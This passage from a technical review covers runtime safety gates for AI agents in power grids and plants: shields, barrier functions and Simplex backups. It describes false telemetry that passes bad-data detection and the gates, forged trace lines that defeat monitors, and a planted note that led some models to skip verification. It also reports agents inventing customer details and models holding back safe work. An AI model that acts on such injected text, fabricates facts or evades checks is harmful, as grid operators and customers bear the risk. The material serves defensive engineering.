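3. Mark every state that breaks a rule. Then mark every state from which the opponent can force the tank into a marked state whatever the controller does, and repeat until there is nothing new to mark. The unmarked states form a control-invariant set.
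4. At run time, allow only actions that lead to an unmarked state for every possible flow.

The finished shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow at two litres per second would raise 94 litres to 100, which is a violation. From 93 litres, the level would reach only 99. Nobody had to work out the 93-litre threshold by hand. The shield disables an action only if that action could lead to a violation in the model, so it interferes as little as possible.

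The guarantee holds only while the tank behaves as the model allows. The construction counts any behaviour the model excludes as a win for the shield, so it guarantees nothing about what follows. A new pump that delivers three litres per second, for example, could take the tank from 93 litres to 102 even with the shield working as designed.

A shield that must guarantee safety against every possible opponent may allow no actions. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents a tool that can use probabilities instead. For each action in each state, it calculates the risk of an eventual safety violation if the system takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield allows actions whose risk is below a threshold, such as 5%. If every action exceeds the threshold, it allows the least risky one.

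An agent that keeps choosing actions right at the risk threshold is not acting "as safely as possible". If ten successive actions each carry an independent 5% risk of a violation, the chance of at least one violation is about 40%. An operator who wants a 5% limit for a whole shift would therefore have to set a much lower threshold for each action.

### Control barrier functions

Shields suit commands with a few options, such as opening or closing a breaker. When a setpoint can take any value, a smaller change in the same direction is often safe, so there is no need to refuse the agent's choice. A *control barrier function* can be used to calculate how much smaller the change must be.

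The method starts from a function h(x) that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. According to a theorem of Nagumo from the 1940s, the set is invariant exactly when h is not decreasing anywhere on the edge. A controller that applied this condition literally could fill a tank at full speed until the water reached the limit, and would then have to stop it instantly. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, use a condition that applies throughout the set:

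dh/dt ≥ −α h(x).

In this simple form, α is a positive constant. The further the system is from the edge, the faster it may approach it, and the permitted speed of approach falls to zero at the edge. If the agent's requested input u_des breaks the condition, a filter replaces it with the permitted input u that minimises (u − u_des)².

For example, a tank might have a water level L of 8 metres, a limit of 10 metres and α = 0.1 per minute. An agent asks for an inflow that would raise the level by 0.5 metres per minute.

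- The distance to the limit is h = 10 − L = 2 metres.
- As the level rises, h falls at the same speed, so the condition is: rate of rise ≤ 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 metres per minute.
- The filter cuts the inflow from 0.5 to 0.2.

At 9 metres the filter permits a rise of 0.1 metres per minute, and at 10 metres it permits none. After t minutes, the distance to the limit is 2e^(−0.1t) metres, so the level is about 9.3 metres after ten minutes and never reaches 10. Under the original request, the level would have reached 10 metres in four minutes.

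The filter must keep running after the gate releases the command. If it approved "0.2 metres per minute" once and the agent then spent 15 minutes reading documents, the tank would be full after ten minutes and the inflow would continue. With a language-model agent, the filter must therefore run in the fast controller that moves the valve, or each release must expire quickly.

The method tolerates small model errors because its condition also applies outside the safe set, where h is negative and the filter requires the level to fall. Ames and colleagues show that a system pushed out of the set by noise or modelling error will move back towards it, though a persistent disturbance may keep it from getting all the way. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Ames, 2016) gives conditions under which a slightly larger set remains invariant. Suppose an unmetered pipe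 adds 0.05 metres per minute to the tank, but the engineer has assumed there is no disturbance. The tank overflows, because the level settles only at 10.5 metres, where the filter requires a fall of exactly 0.05 metres per minute. An engineer who knows the disturbance can't exceed 0.05 could instead give the filter a limit of 9.5 metres, and the true level would stop at 10.

The filter also works only if some available action satisfies its condition. If a stream that nobody can shut off raises the level by 0.3 metres per minute, no setting of the agent's valve will bring the rise down to 0.2. The formula h = 10 − L is then not a valid barrier function, and engineers have to find another, perhaps with a smaller safe set.

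### Where each method stops scaling

Rafy's check solves one set of linear equations, which utilities already do for networks with thousands of buses. More realistic rules take more computation. A gate would need up to 9,517 further power flows to test whether Hangzhou's grid would survive the loss of any one of its 9,517 lines after a command. Checking voltage limits requires the full alternating-current equations, and checking stability requires a simulation over time. Even in Vyas and Mercangöz's much smaller plant, simulation took about 117 of the 147 minutes that GPT-5 nano and the twin needed for all their decisions.

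Finding the largest control-invariant set is harder. *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* finds it by working backwards from the states that break a limit, using a grid that covers every combination of the system's variables. With 100 points per variable, two variables need 10,000 points and six need a trillion. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) puts the usual practical limit below six state variables. Vyas and Mercangöz's plant has 41 that change over time, which would need 10⁸² points.

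Shields have a similar difficulty. One water tank needs 602 game states, so a joint model of two such tanks could need 602², or about 362,000, and a model of ten could need more than 10²⁷. Engineers keep the model small by leaving out everything irrelevant to the rule, but Pranger and Könighofer say that doing this without losing the guarantee takes considerable expertise. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) splits the model into connected parts and computes their shields in parallel. This should work better for a plant whose units interact at only a few points than for a meshed power grid, where opening one line changes the flow on many others.

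Once engineers have a barrier function, using it takes little computation because the filter only has to satisfy a single condition at each step. Finding a valid function for a nonlinear system with limited actuators is hard, and Schoellig and colleagues note that the functions people do find usually cover only part of the true safe set. One approach derives the set from a backup controller known to work, but *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability* (2026) leaves systems with many variables to future work.

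*Predictive safety filters* check each proposed action at run time, which avoids computing a large safe set in advance. The filter searches for a sequence of later actions that keeps the system within its limits and ends in a small set that engineers have already proved invariant. If it finds such a sequence, it releases the action unchanged. Otherwise, it makes the smallest adjustment that allows one. For a linear system with simple limits, the search is a standard optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. For a nonlinear plant, the problem is in general nonconvex, so a solver may fail to find a safe sequence that exists. The filter must also return a result before the plant's state has moved on.

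## Whether the checker sees the true state

A digital twin uses an estimate of the grid's present state to predict what an action will do. If the estimate is wrong, a gate can apply the right rule, calculate correctly and still release a dangerous command.

Suppose the three lines, each rated at 40 MW, together carry 90 MW to a town, but false readings put the total at 60 MW. The agent calculates that there is spare capacity and proposes to open line 2. Because the gate uses the same false readings, it predicts 30 MW on each of the other lines and releases the command. Each then carries 45 MW, above the 40 MW rating.

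*Agreement Is Not Assurance* uses the term *shared-evidence failure* for cases where corrupted measurements or records lead a gate to approve an action that breaks a real limit. Rafy's proof does not cover these cases. Either an attacker or a typing error in an equipment register can cause the failure, and the gate usually cannot distinguish between the two.

### Why bad-data detection can miss it

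Control rooms already screen their measurements. A *state estimator* finds the grid state that best fits all the readings, and *bad-data detection* raises an alarm if the remaining mismatch, called the *residual*, is too large. In the three-line grid, a meter at the power station reads 90 MW and a meter on each line reads 30 MW. If one line meter fails and reads 10 MW, the line readings add up to 70 MW instead of 90, so the residual is large.

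But if somebody lowers all four readings by a third, the station shows 60 MW and each line shows 20 MW. The numbers still add up, so there is no alarm.

The general case takes one line of algebra. Write the readings as z = Hx + e, where x is the true state, H converts a state into the readings it should produce, and e is ordinary meter error. Adding Hc to the readings, for any c, gives

z + Hc = H(x + c) + e.

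The same meters, with the same errors, would give exactly these readings if the true state were x + c, so the estimate shifts by c and the residual does not change. In the three-line grid, x is the phase-angle difference of 0.1 radians, and c is about −0.033.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved this for the DC approximation. They note that the attacker must know the grid's current layout, which changes with every maintenance job, and must alter readings from several meters, many of them inside protected substations. Experienced operators may also notice that something is wrong.

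False data can pass a residual test even when the test uses the full alternating-current equations. Xiao and Weng (2026) explain in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* that a residual test measures how far the readings are from the nearest physically consistent set. False data close to a consistent set can therefore pass whichever residual test the operator uses.

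Checks on messages between AI agents can have a similar blind spot. *GridAnchor* (Bahi and Masrur, 2026) trained a verifier to compare the claims of forecasting, estimation and dispatch agents with measurements and a grid model. The verifier kept every bus within its voltage limits on the simulated test days, but it missed most outdated messages that were still coherent.

### A feeder with a hidden true state

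*Agreement Is Not Assurance* measures how false data affects a gate. The tests use a simulated feeder (a local network that delivers power to customers) with 123 buses and 26 solar installations. Solar power raises the voltage where it enters the feeder, and the voltage must stay between 95% and 105% of its nominal value, so the operator caps the output of some installations. Each test case is a request to raise the caps on two to five of them.

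The simulation contains two grids. The hidden true grid determines what a request would do, but the gate has access only to the operator's twin, with its own records and measurements. The gate can therefore be wrong, unlike in Rafy's main test.

The operator has few measurements. The utility's own sensors cover the substation, the voltage regulators and four switches. Forecasts of customer demand are typically off by 30%. The solar installations report their own output and voltage, but these reports travel through vendors' cloud services. The paper cites a 2025 study that found 46 vulnerabilities in the inverters and cloud platforms of three major vendors.

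The feeder has few other measurements to check the solar reports against. If an installation's reported power changes, typically only about 1% of the change appears in the residual for that reading, and the rest goes into the estimate.

All 1,654 requests bring the feeder's highest voltage close to the safety limit. Safe requests bring it to between 104% and 104.95% of nominal, and unsafe ones to between 105.05% and 106.5%. The simulated attacker controls all the solar telemetry and knows the operator's model, but cannot alter the utility's own sensors or the customers' smart meters.

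When fed false telemetry, a digital twin with bad-data detection approved 95% of the unsafe requests in the attacked cases, though it would have rejected 99% of them with accurate data. The attack typically raised the bad-data statistic by 0.9, but a rise of about 30 was needed to trigger an alarm.

### Rechecking the claim with other meters

The paper's alternative, *evidence-independent verification*, adds a second step after the ordinary gate has approved a request. The gate reads four smart meters at the points where it expects the request to raise the voltage most. It then repeats the safety calculation at each one:

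measured voltage + predicted rise ≤ 105%.

For example, suppose the true voltage is 104.2%, false telemetry has lowered the estimate to 103.4%, and the request will add 1.2 points. The ordinary gate predicts 104.6% and approves. The second calculation, which does not use the false estimate, gives 105.4%, so the gate refuses the request and passes it to a human operator.

The table compares this gate with simpler remedies. Each row adds something to the twin with bad-data detection.

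| Added check | Unsafe requests approved, false telemetry | Unsafe requests approved, wrong phase record | Safe requests rejected, correct data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 42% | 3% |
| Safety margin of 0.5% | 71% | 13% | 51% |
| Safety margin of 1% | 22% | 0% | 100% |
| Second reading from the solar telemetry, compared with the estimate | 94% | 41% | 3% |
| Four smart meters, compared with the estimate | 58% | 40% | 4% |
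| Four smart meters, safety claim recalculated | 3% | 28% | 21% |
| Small trial step (the probe) | 94% | 21% | 3% |
| Safety claim recalculated, then the probe | 3% | 12% | 22% |

Wider margins are a poor defence against falsified telemetry, because an attacker who knows the margin chooses false values just within it. Reading the same telemetry again is almost useless, since the attacker sends the same false value again.

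In the rows for four smart meters, the gate uses the same readings in two ways. When it only checked whether the readings agreed with the estimate, it approved 58% of unsafe requests, because the attacker shifted the estimate at a few points and by amounts that ordinary meter error could explain. When it recalculated the safety claim from the readings, it approved 3%. With the probe added, it approved 3.1% (95% interval 1.3% to 7.3%), and none of the approved requests exceeded the limit by more than 0.5%.

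An engineer could also feed the new readings into the state estimator, which is designed to combine measurements. With both methods tuned to the same rate of false rejections, the estimator approved 32% of unsafe requests and the direct recalculation approved 8%. The estimator combines readings from the four uncompromised meters with many false ones, so they typically corrected only 16% of the attacker's shift. Setting the estimator to treat all solar telemetry as unreliable reduced its approval of unsafe requests to 10%, but the engineer has to know in advance which source is unreliable. When an attacker controlled the telemetry of only one group of installations, the estimator with this setting did better than the recalculation by about eight percentage points.

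The gate's choice of meters also matters. When it picked the points with the highest estimated voltage, the attacker could lower the estimate at the critical point so that the gate did not select the meter there. Unsafe approvals then rose from 3% to 15%.

The gate also rejects 22% of safe requests, mostly because of meter error. This rate would be lower in ordinary operation, because every safe request in the test was within 1% of the limit. The recalculation rejected 56% of those within 0.25% of the limit but only 1% of those furthest from it. More accurate meters also lower the rate. The recalculation rejected 36% of safe requests when the meters had a fixed error of 0.5%, and 9% when the error was 0.1%. With sixteen meters, the gate approved only 0.2% of unsafe requests but rejected 37% of safe ones, because each extra meter is another chance for an error to push a reading past the limit.

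### When the records are wrong

Smart meters are independent of the solar telemetry, but using them as a check still depends on the utility's records. A feeder has three live conductors, called phases, and a small solar installation usually connects to only one. If the register lists the wrong phase, the twin predicts the voltage rise on the wrong conductor. The gate may also use readings from the wrong meters, because their phase labels come from the same register. Recalculating the claim reduced unsafe approvals only from 42% to 28%.

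The *bounded probe* tests the twin's prediction. The gate first releases a quarter or half of the requested increase, measures how the voltage changes, and compares the change with the prediction. If they do not match, the gate blocks the rest of the request. A meter that always reads 0.3% too high does so before and after the partial release, so its error cancels out of the measured change.

With the probe, unsafe approvals fell to 12%. Most of the unsafe requests that the gate still approved had received only the quarter-size probe, whose effect was often too small to distinguish from meter noise. The gate also rejected 30% of the safe requests in these cases, but an operator would want to know about them because the gate's model of the feeder was wrong. The probe also reduced unsafe approvals for other errors, from 24% to 10% when a power line's recorded impedance was too low, and from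 12% to 3% when an installation's automatic voltage control was off but the register listed it as on.

A probe barely helped against false telemetry, because the twin predicts the response correctly and only its starting point is false. *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (2025) covers a related technique for that problem, *moving-target defence*, in which the operator changes the grid's electrical properties so that data faked for the old configuration no longer fit.

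The probe is also a real action on the grid. It never pushed the feeder over its limit when the data were correct, but did so in 0.1% of trials with wrong phase records.

### Attacks fitted to the gate

The 3.1% result comes from attacks aimed at the ordinary gate. The study then let the attacker choose the best of 18 candidate attacks for each gate. The attacker knew the gate's settings and which meters it would read, but not the readings. The new gate approved 87% of 143 fresh unsafe requests.

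The twin calculated the predicted rise partly from the installations' reported output, so false telemetry could still distort one of the two numbers in the sum. The fix was to calculate the rise from the caps the operator had set, which the attacker could not change.

After the fix, the best attack got 20% of unsafe requests through, compared with 11% for an attack aimed at the ordinary gate on the same requests. For the estimator with the same meter readings, the figure was 78%. Most of the unsafe requests that passed the new gate were minor violations, and it approved only 1.7% of the requests that exceeded the limit by more than 0.5%. The 20% figure comes from one set of candidates, and a more inventive attacker might do better. For a utility that expects attackers to study its gate, 20% is the more realistic of the two headline figures.

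### Whether language models check for themselves

The same study also used language models as the agent. Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 each received requests and tools for running the estimator, querying the twin, reading smart meters and applying a probe. Each tool's output was labeled with its source. The models did not have to use the meters, and the prediction was that they would fail as the ordinary gate had.

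The models mostly did not trust the estimate. They read meters in 89% to 100% of episodes, noticed when the readings were higher than the estimate, and trimmed, rejected or escalated the request. None of the 174 unsafe requests under false telemetry ended in a violation, while a simple script that trusted the estimate executed all of them.

The study then added a note, supposedly from the company that manages the solar installations, saying that verification was not required. Haiku approved two of 29 unsafe requests without reading a meter. Sonnet approved one after reading twelve meters, all in the wrong place. Opus approved none. Applying the independent gate to the models' decisions removed all the violations that the note had caused.

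Writing the checking procedure into the prompt did not clearly help. When the phase records were wrong, violations among 23 unsafe requests went from four to one for Haiku, from one to four for Sonnet and from none to two for Opus. These differences could easily be due to chance. The models were also overcautious, releasing 68% to 76% of the power that was safe to release, whereas the trusting script combined with the gate released 96%.

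In a further trial, Haiku and Sonnet could call the gate as a tool. When the check was optional, Haiku used it in 93% of episodes and Sonnet in all of them. Making it mandatory did not reduce violations. Out of 164 unsafe cases, Haiku's violations went from 10 to 12 and Sonnet's from 11 to 14, and both increases are within chance. Nearly all the violations were requests that the checker had wrongly passed, mostly because of phase errors, so calling it more often could not help.

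Requiring the check matters when an agent would not otherwise run it. A script that never called the tool caused 72 violations when the check was optional and none when it was mandatory, although it then released no power. A utility cannot know that its next model, or its present one after reading a hostile document, will be as careful as Sonnet was here. The requirement reduced safe release by only 2 to 5 percentage points for the two models, so it is a worthwhile precaution.

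Other tests give less reason to trust voluntary checking. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) altered the results that tools returned to 14 models. When web searches returned a plausible false answer, the models repeated it 68% of the time on average, and 56% of the time on questions they had answered correctly without searching. Some models questioned the result in their reasoning but still passed it on without a warning. Telling the models to verify results reduced the problem. The grid agents probably did better because they had a second, clearly labelled source. In the search test, a further search was likely to return the same false answer because the researchers had rewritten the search results.

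### Forged history in software traces

A gate that checks rules about past events depends on an accurate trace as much as a twin depends on accurate measurements. Kekatos and colleagues showed this using 403 recorded banking attacks that their rule against transfers to unknown payees had flagged. To each recording they added one line that named the attacker's account in the format of an account record. The rule then accepted the payee in 94% of them. A similar rule for email recipients failed in 99% of 203 flagged runs. The monitor itself treated the account as known because of the added line, so the attack did not depend on deceiving the language model.

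Accepting only lines that come from tools does not solve this, since injected text often arrives inside a tool's output. The repaired rule instead ties each value to a lookup, so a payee counts as known only if it appears in the reply to a query the agent issued. The planted lines were not part of any such reply, and the failure rate fell to zero. The rule flagged the same number of attacks and raised the same number of false alarms as before.

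The two versions of the rule therefore look identical on recordings without planted lines, so a test suite must include such lines to reveal the difference. The repair does not protect against someone who can forge a lookup or take over the tool that answers it.

Signed records make it harder to fake a lookup. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the software that runs the tools signs a receipt for every call, with digests of the input and output. It uses a key that the language model cannot read, so the model cannot forge a receipt for a call that never happened. However, the receipt is still valid if the tool returns a false meter reading.

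Gates can also require evidence for every fact an action depends on. The gate in *Hallucination as Exploit* (2026) blocks any action whose supporting facts lack an accepted certificate. When the researchers removed the record of where evidence came from, the protection collapsed because the gate again treated untrusted observations as authoritative. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, recommends tracing each value in a tool call to its source for the same reason. For the breaker rule, an approval should count only if it comes from the permit system's reply to a query about that breaker. Preferably, the gate should send the query itself.

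A second language model offers no protection against omissions in a tool's output if it checks the first model's answer against that same output. Jeffries (2026) studied an AI research assistant for a historical archive in *Who Verifies the Tools?*. The assistant's search tool printed "Found 20 document(s)" for a year with 4,772 matches, because it never fetched more than 20. Across three kinds of omission like this one, verifier models accepted a false answer in all 90 trials, but rejected it in all 90 when the tool's output stated the missing facts.

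Jeffries also tested verifiers on 46 false answers that agents had written themselves. When asked whether the tool's output supported the answer, the verifiers accepted 96%. They accepted 61% when they were also given the missing facts, and 98% when they were instead asked whether the answer was correct, without the facts. With both changes, they accepted none. As on the feeder, independent evidence worked well only when the checker used it to judge the claim itself.

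### What counts as independent

Whether two sources are independent depends on the fault. Smart meters protect against false solar telemetry but rely on the same phase records as the digital twin. If those records are wrong and there is no attack, a second reading from the solar telemetry is nearly as useful as one from a smart meter.

Agreement among sensors can even lead a system to reject a correct reading. In 2008 an Airbus A320 crashed on a test flight off the French coast after water froze in two of its three angle-of-attack sensors. The two stuck sensors agreed, so the flight computers rejected the correct reading from the third. Safety standards therefore require engineers to look for such common causes of failure.

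A network intended to be separate may still give attackers a way in. CERT Polska (2026), Poland's computer emergency team, spent more than three months investigating a December 2025 attack on a combined heat and power plant. It found a previously unobserved attack route involving a private APN, a mobile-network connection reserved for one organisation. A utility that relies on such a link for its independent readings should trace the whole path, including who can log in at each end.

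Every number in the calculation also has to come from an independent source. In the three-line grid, suppose the gate takes trustworthy readings of 30 MW from lines 1 and 3 but accepts the false figure of 20 MW for line 2. It expects each remaining line to pick up 10 MW and carry 40 MW, just within the rating, so it releases the command. Each line would actually carry 45 MW, which exceeds the rating. The gate therefore also needs an independent reading from line 2, even though that is the line the agent is asking to switch off.

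Smart meters take minutes to return an independent reading, so *Agreement Is Not Assurance* suggests using them only when the twin predicts a voltage close to the limit. But an attacker can falsify the estimate behind that prediction and so avoid the check. In the language-model trials, some attacks aimed to make the voltage look 1.5% below the limit, so a utility would need to use the meters within a wider margin than that.

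A probe works better for actions that can be taken in part. An operator can release a quarter of a solar farm's extra output, but a breaker is either open or closed. Before a switching command, the gate could instead have a generator change its output slightly and check whether the flows on nearby lines respond as the twin predicts. That would test the twin's model of the present network, but not its prediction for the network with the line removed.

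## What happens after an action is blocked

If a gate stops an email assistant from sending a message, the message stays in the drafts folder and usually nothing is lost. On a power grid, conditions keep changing after an action is blocked. For example, if an agent proposes a way to relieve an overheating line and the gate blocks it because smart meter readings don't match the state estimate, the line keeps overheating.

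Doing nothing is acceptable only if the system is already in a *safe state*, a condition in which it can remain without harm. A car can reach one by stopping. Aeroplanes and spacecraft cannot stop, but an aeroplane can circle and a spacecraft can coast in a safe orbit (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, 2021). A power grid has no equivalent, because switching it off ends the essential service it provides.

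### Seven responses, and a case where each is wrong

A gate that won't release a command as written has several options.

| Response | Where it works | Where it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Block the command | An order to open a healthy line without approval | The command would have relieved an overload |
| Clip it to a permitted value | A generator change slightly above the limit | The agent raises fuel and air together, and clipping only the air leaves unburnt fuel |
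| Substitute another action | Starting the standby pump when the requested one has failed | A repair crew is working on the standby pump |
| Delay it | Holding a closing command until the crew reports clear | The equipment will overheat before the missing information arrives |
| Roll back | Restoring the previous temperature setpoint | Reclosing a breaker after a crew has started work on the dead line |
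| Hand over to a backup controller | Keeping a tank below its limit | The backup uses the same faulty level sensor |
| Escalate to a person | A choice between two planned outages | The limit will be broken before anyone can read the message |

The right response depends on the command's purpose as well as the rule it breaks. Suppose each generator change is limited to 20 megawatts, as in the earlier example, and an agent requests a 25-megawatt cut to relieve an overloaded line. Blocking the command leaves the whole overload in place, whereas clipping it to 20 megawatts removes most of the overload. A gate can also combine responses, for instance by clipping the command now and asking a dispatcher about the remaining 5 megawatts.

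*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a gate that can pause, stop or roll back a robot's action after it has started, or hand the action to a person. Qin, Luan and colleagues note that rollback cannot undo a dropped object or a collision, and that an over-strict rule may freeze a robot in the middle of a task.

In 1,000 simulated trials, the researchers' system reduced how often a robot continued unsafely from 100% of cases to 22.2%, and recovery succeeded 90.7% of the time. These figures are little evidence of how real robots would perform, because the researchers chose how likely the software was to notice a violation. Their settings implied a detection rate of 60%, and the simulation produced 61.3%.

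### The Simplex architecture

The best-developed design for a backup controller is the *Simplex architecture*, which *GURU* (2026) traces to a 2001 paper by Sha. It lets engineers use a controller they cannot verify by pairing it with a simpler one they can verify. According to *S3A* (2012), it had already been used in pacemakers and aircraft electronics.

The design has an untrusted controller, a verified backup and a decision module that switches between them. The decision module relies on a set R of *recoverable states*. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines R as a set of states that lies within the system's limits and is invariant under the backup, meaning that the backup never lets the system leave R. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything, but it is already outside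 R.

In the basic version, the same steps run in every control cycle:

1. The untrusted controller proposes an input.
2. The decision module predicts the state that this input would produce.
3. If the predicted state is in R, the input goes to the plant.
4. If not, the plant receives the backup's input instead.

The guarantee follows by induction. The system starts in R. The check in step 3 accepts an input only if it leads to another state in R. If the check rejects an input, the backup takes over and, by definition, keeps the system in R. The proof doesn't depend on how the untrusted controller behaves, so the guarantee holds even if that controller is a language model or a person choosing inputs at random.

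The proof assumes that the backup and the decision module always run on schedule. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the guarantee fails if an operating system fault crashes either of them. *S3A* therefore moves both to a dedicated chip, separate from the processor that runs the untrusted controller. If a utility runs its agent, gate and backup on one server, a fault in that server can stop all three.

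Engineers must also decide when to return control to the agent after a backup controller takes over. An *unlatched* design returns it as soon as the danger condition clears, but control can then switch rapidly between the agent and the backup, wearing out valves or breakers. A *latched* design keeps the backup in control until a separate condition is met, such as a fixed time passing or an operator resetting the system. Latching seems better for a language-model agent, which might otherwise propose the same action again as soon as it regains control.

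One backup may not be enough, because escaping one danger may worsen another. For example, an aircraft could be about to hit the ground and enter forbidden airspace at once. Hobbs and colleagues describe a modular design that deals with the most critical danger first, even if the aircraft then enters the forbidden airspace. An integrated design searches for a manoeuvre that avoids both dangers, but costs more and takes longer to build. Similarly, in a plant, a backup that drains a vessel to lower its pressure could overfill the next one.

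Finding R is the other difficulty. If engineers can verify only a small part of it, the backup takes over when it doesn't need to. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) traces much of the design problem to how well engineers can describe R. The decision module can avoid computing R in advance by simulating the backup's response at run time and checking the result, as a predictive safety filter does. The backup then doesn't need to be reliable, because if it fails to find a new escape route, the system follows the last one that passed the check.

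*GURU* applies Simplex to AI agents. Learned agents propose actions, a rules engine decides on them, and validated conventional software, such as a solver, is the verified tier. This suits a control room, where engineers already have trusted software for many calculations. But a solver that can produce a correct generator schedule is a backup only if it finishes in time and is authorized to carry out the schedule.

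### How delay shrinks the recoverable set

A car heading for a wall at v metres per second, braking at b metres per second squared, needs v²/(2b) metres to stop. At 20 metres per second with b = 5, it needs 40 metres, so the car can brake in time, and its state is recoverable, whenever more than 40 metres remain.

This assumes that braking begins instantly. In reality, the sensor takes time to report, the decision module takes time to compute, and the brakes take time to grip. Let these delays add up to τ seconds, and suppose the untrusted controller accelerates at a throughout. Before braking starts, the car travels vτ + ½aτ² and its speed rises to v + aτ. The distance it needs is therefore

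D = vτ + ½aτ² + (v + aτ)²/2b.

With a = 3 and b = 5, the results are:

| Total delay | Distance needed at 20 m/s | Highest recoverable speed 60 m from the wall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 m | 24.5 m/s |
| 0.5 seconds | 57 m | 20.7 m/s |
| 1 second | 74 m | 17.3 m/s |
| 2 seconds | 114 m | 11.6 m/s |

A one-second delay adds 34 metres to the stopping distance. The car covers 21.5 metres in that second, and the rest is extra braking distance, because the car is going faster when the brakes take hold.

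*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a common shortcut: shrink R by a margin based on the state's maximum rate of change and the length of one control cycle. If a tank's inlet can raise the level by 0.5 metres per minute and the gate checks every two minutes, the margin is one metre. A slow check therefore reduces the plant's usable capacity even when nothing goes wrong, because the plant can never use that last metre.

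The acceleration *a* must be the worst case that the hardware allows. If engineers instead use the highest acceleration they have seen from the current agent, a new model could exceed it and break the guarantee. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) warns that a natural and widely used way of certifying these gates leaves the safety argument dependent on the agent.

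### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The US Air Force has used a backup of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), on F-16 fighters since late 2014. Here the pilot is the untrusted controller. The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if recovery began now and compares it with a digital terrain map. When the predicted path, plus a buffer, touches the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g.

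In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9g. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, flying nearby, radioed three times for the student to recover. Auto GCAS took over at about the time of the third call, and the aircraft levelled out less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

In *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, Weber (2024) reports for the Air Force Research Laboratory that flying an undamaged aircraft into terrain accounts for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The laboratory's page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, and states that it can prevent 98% of F-16 pilot deaths from these crashes. *Auto GCAS*, by the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, puts the count at 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Before the system entered service, a test team completed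 about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 flight hours, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

These are strong results for a backup in daily use, since a crash was almost certain without it in a case like the student's. But they include only successes, and a failure rate would also require the number of times the system failed to act when it should have and the number of times it acted needlessly.

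The designers ranked "do no harm" first among their requirements, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" last. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. The recovery must not start during landing or aerial refuelling, at very low speed, or when a supporting subsystem has failed. A faulty navigation unit could otherwise make the aircraft roll upside down and pull into the ground. The pilot can interrupt a recovery, start one by hand, choose a lower level of protection or turn the system off.

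To avoid needless interventions, researchers measured in 1995 how late pilots would pull up from a dive. The pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pulled up when they felt they had to. From these flights, the designers derived a limit of 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment to pull up. An alert pilot would already have acted by then, so a system that waits until this limit will rarely interrupt one.

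Auto GCAS will be hard to copy directly in industrial plants and power grids. It deals with one danger, hitting the ground, using one manoeuvre and an accurate terrain map, and pulling up is nearly always right. No single action is as widely correct for a distribution grid or a chemical plant, so engineers would need a separate backup action for each group of faults.

### The verifier tax

Office agents have no physical backup, so when a gate blocks an action, they have to think of another. A widely cited result suggests they are bad at this. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) found that in most settings, agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and within the rules, even when the gate blocked up to 94% of rule-breaking actions.

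The experiment used τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark from the Agent-C tests. Each of the 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks ran three times for every combination of two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, and three designs, for a total of 2,970 runs. In the plain design, the model acts directly. In the gated design, one copy of the model plans, another acts and a third judges each action against the written policy. The third design also has a judge, but the judge isn't given the policy. When a judge rejects an action, the agent receives a criticism and can try again, up to three attempts in total.

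| Model and tasks | Completed, no gate | Completed, gate with policy | Completed within the rules, no gate | Completed within the rules, gate with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

The models were poor at these tasks even without the gate, with safe-completion rates of at most 2.6%, so the gate did not cause the low rates. Rejections alone also did limited damage. Runs with a rejection but no other error succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for runs with neither. The clearest overhead was computation, because planning and judging together doubled or nearly tripled the number of tokens processed.

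The 94% figure applies only to GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks. It is hard to reconcile with the table, where nearly every retail task that this model completed still involved a violation. Most of those violations were invented customer or order details. In one run without a gate, a customer was reluctant to identify themselves, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The tool accepted this, and the run scored full marks on the benchmark. A judge that reads only the text of a request may not detect that nobody supplied the name, and here the judge was the same small model that had made it up.

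The gate also let an action through after three rejections. This happened in only 28 runs, so it barely affected the totals, but a gate that controls a breaker could never be allowed to do this.

Dantas and colleagues attribute the result to agents finding other unsafe routes, but they rate the evidence as very low certainty because it comes from a single unreplicated study. On retail tasks, Agent-C's exact rules had the opposite effect and increased safe completions.

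### Giving the agent a permitted way forward

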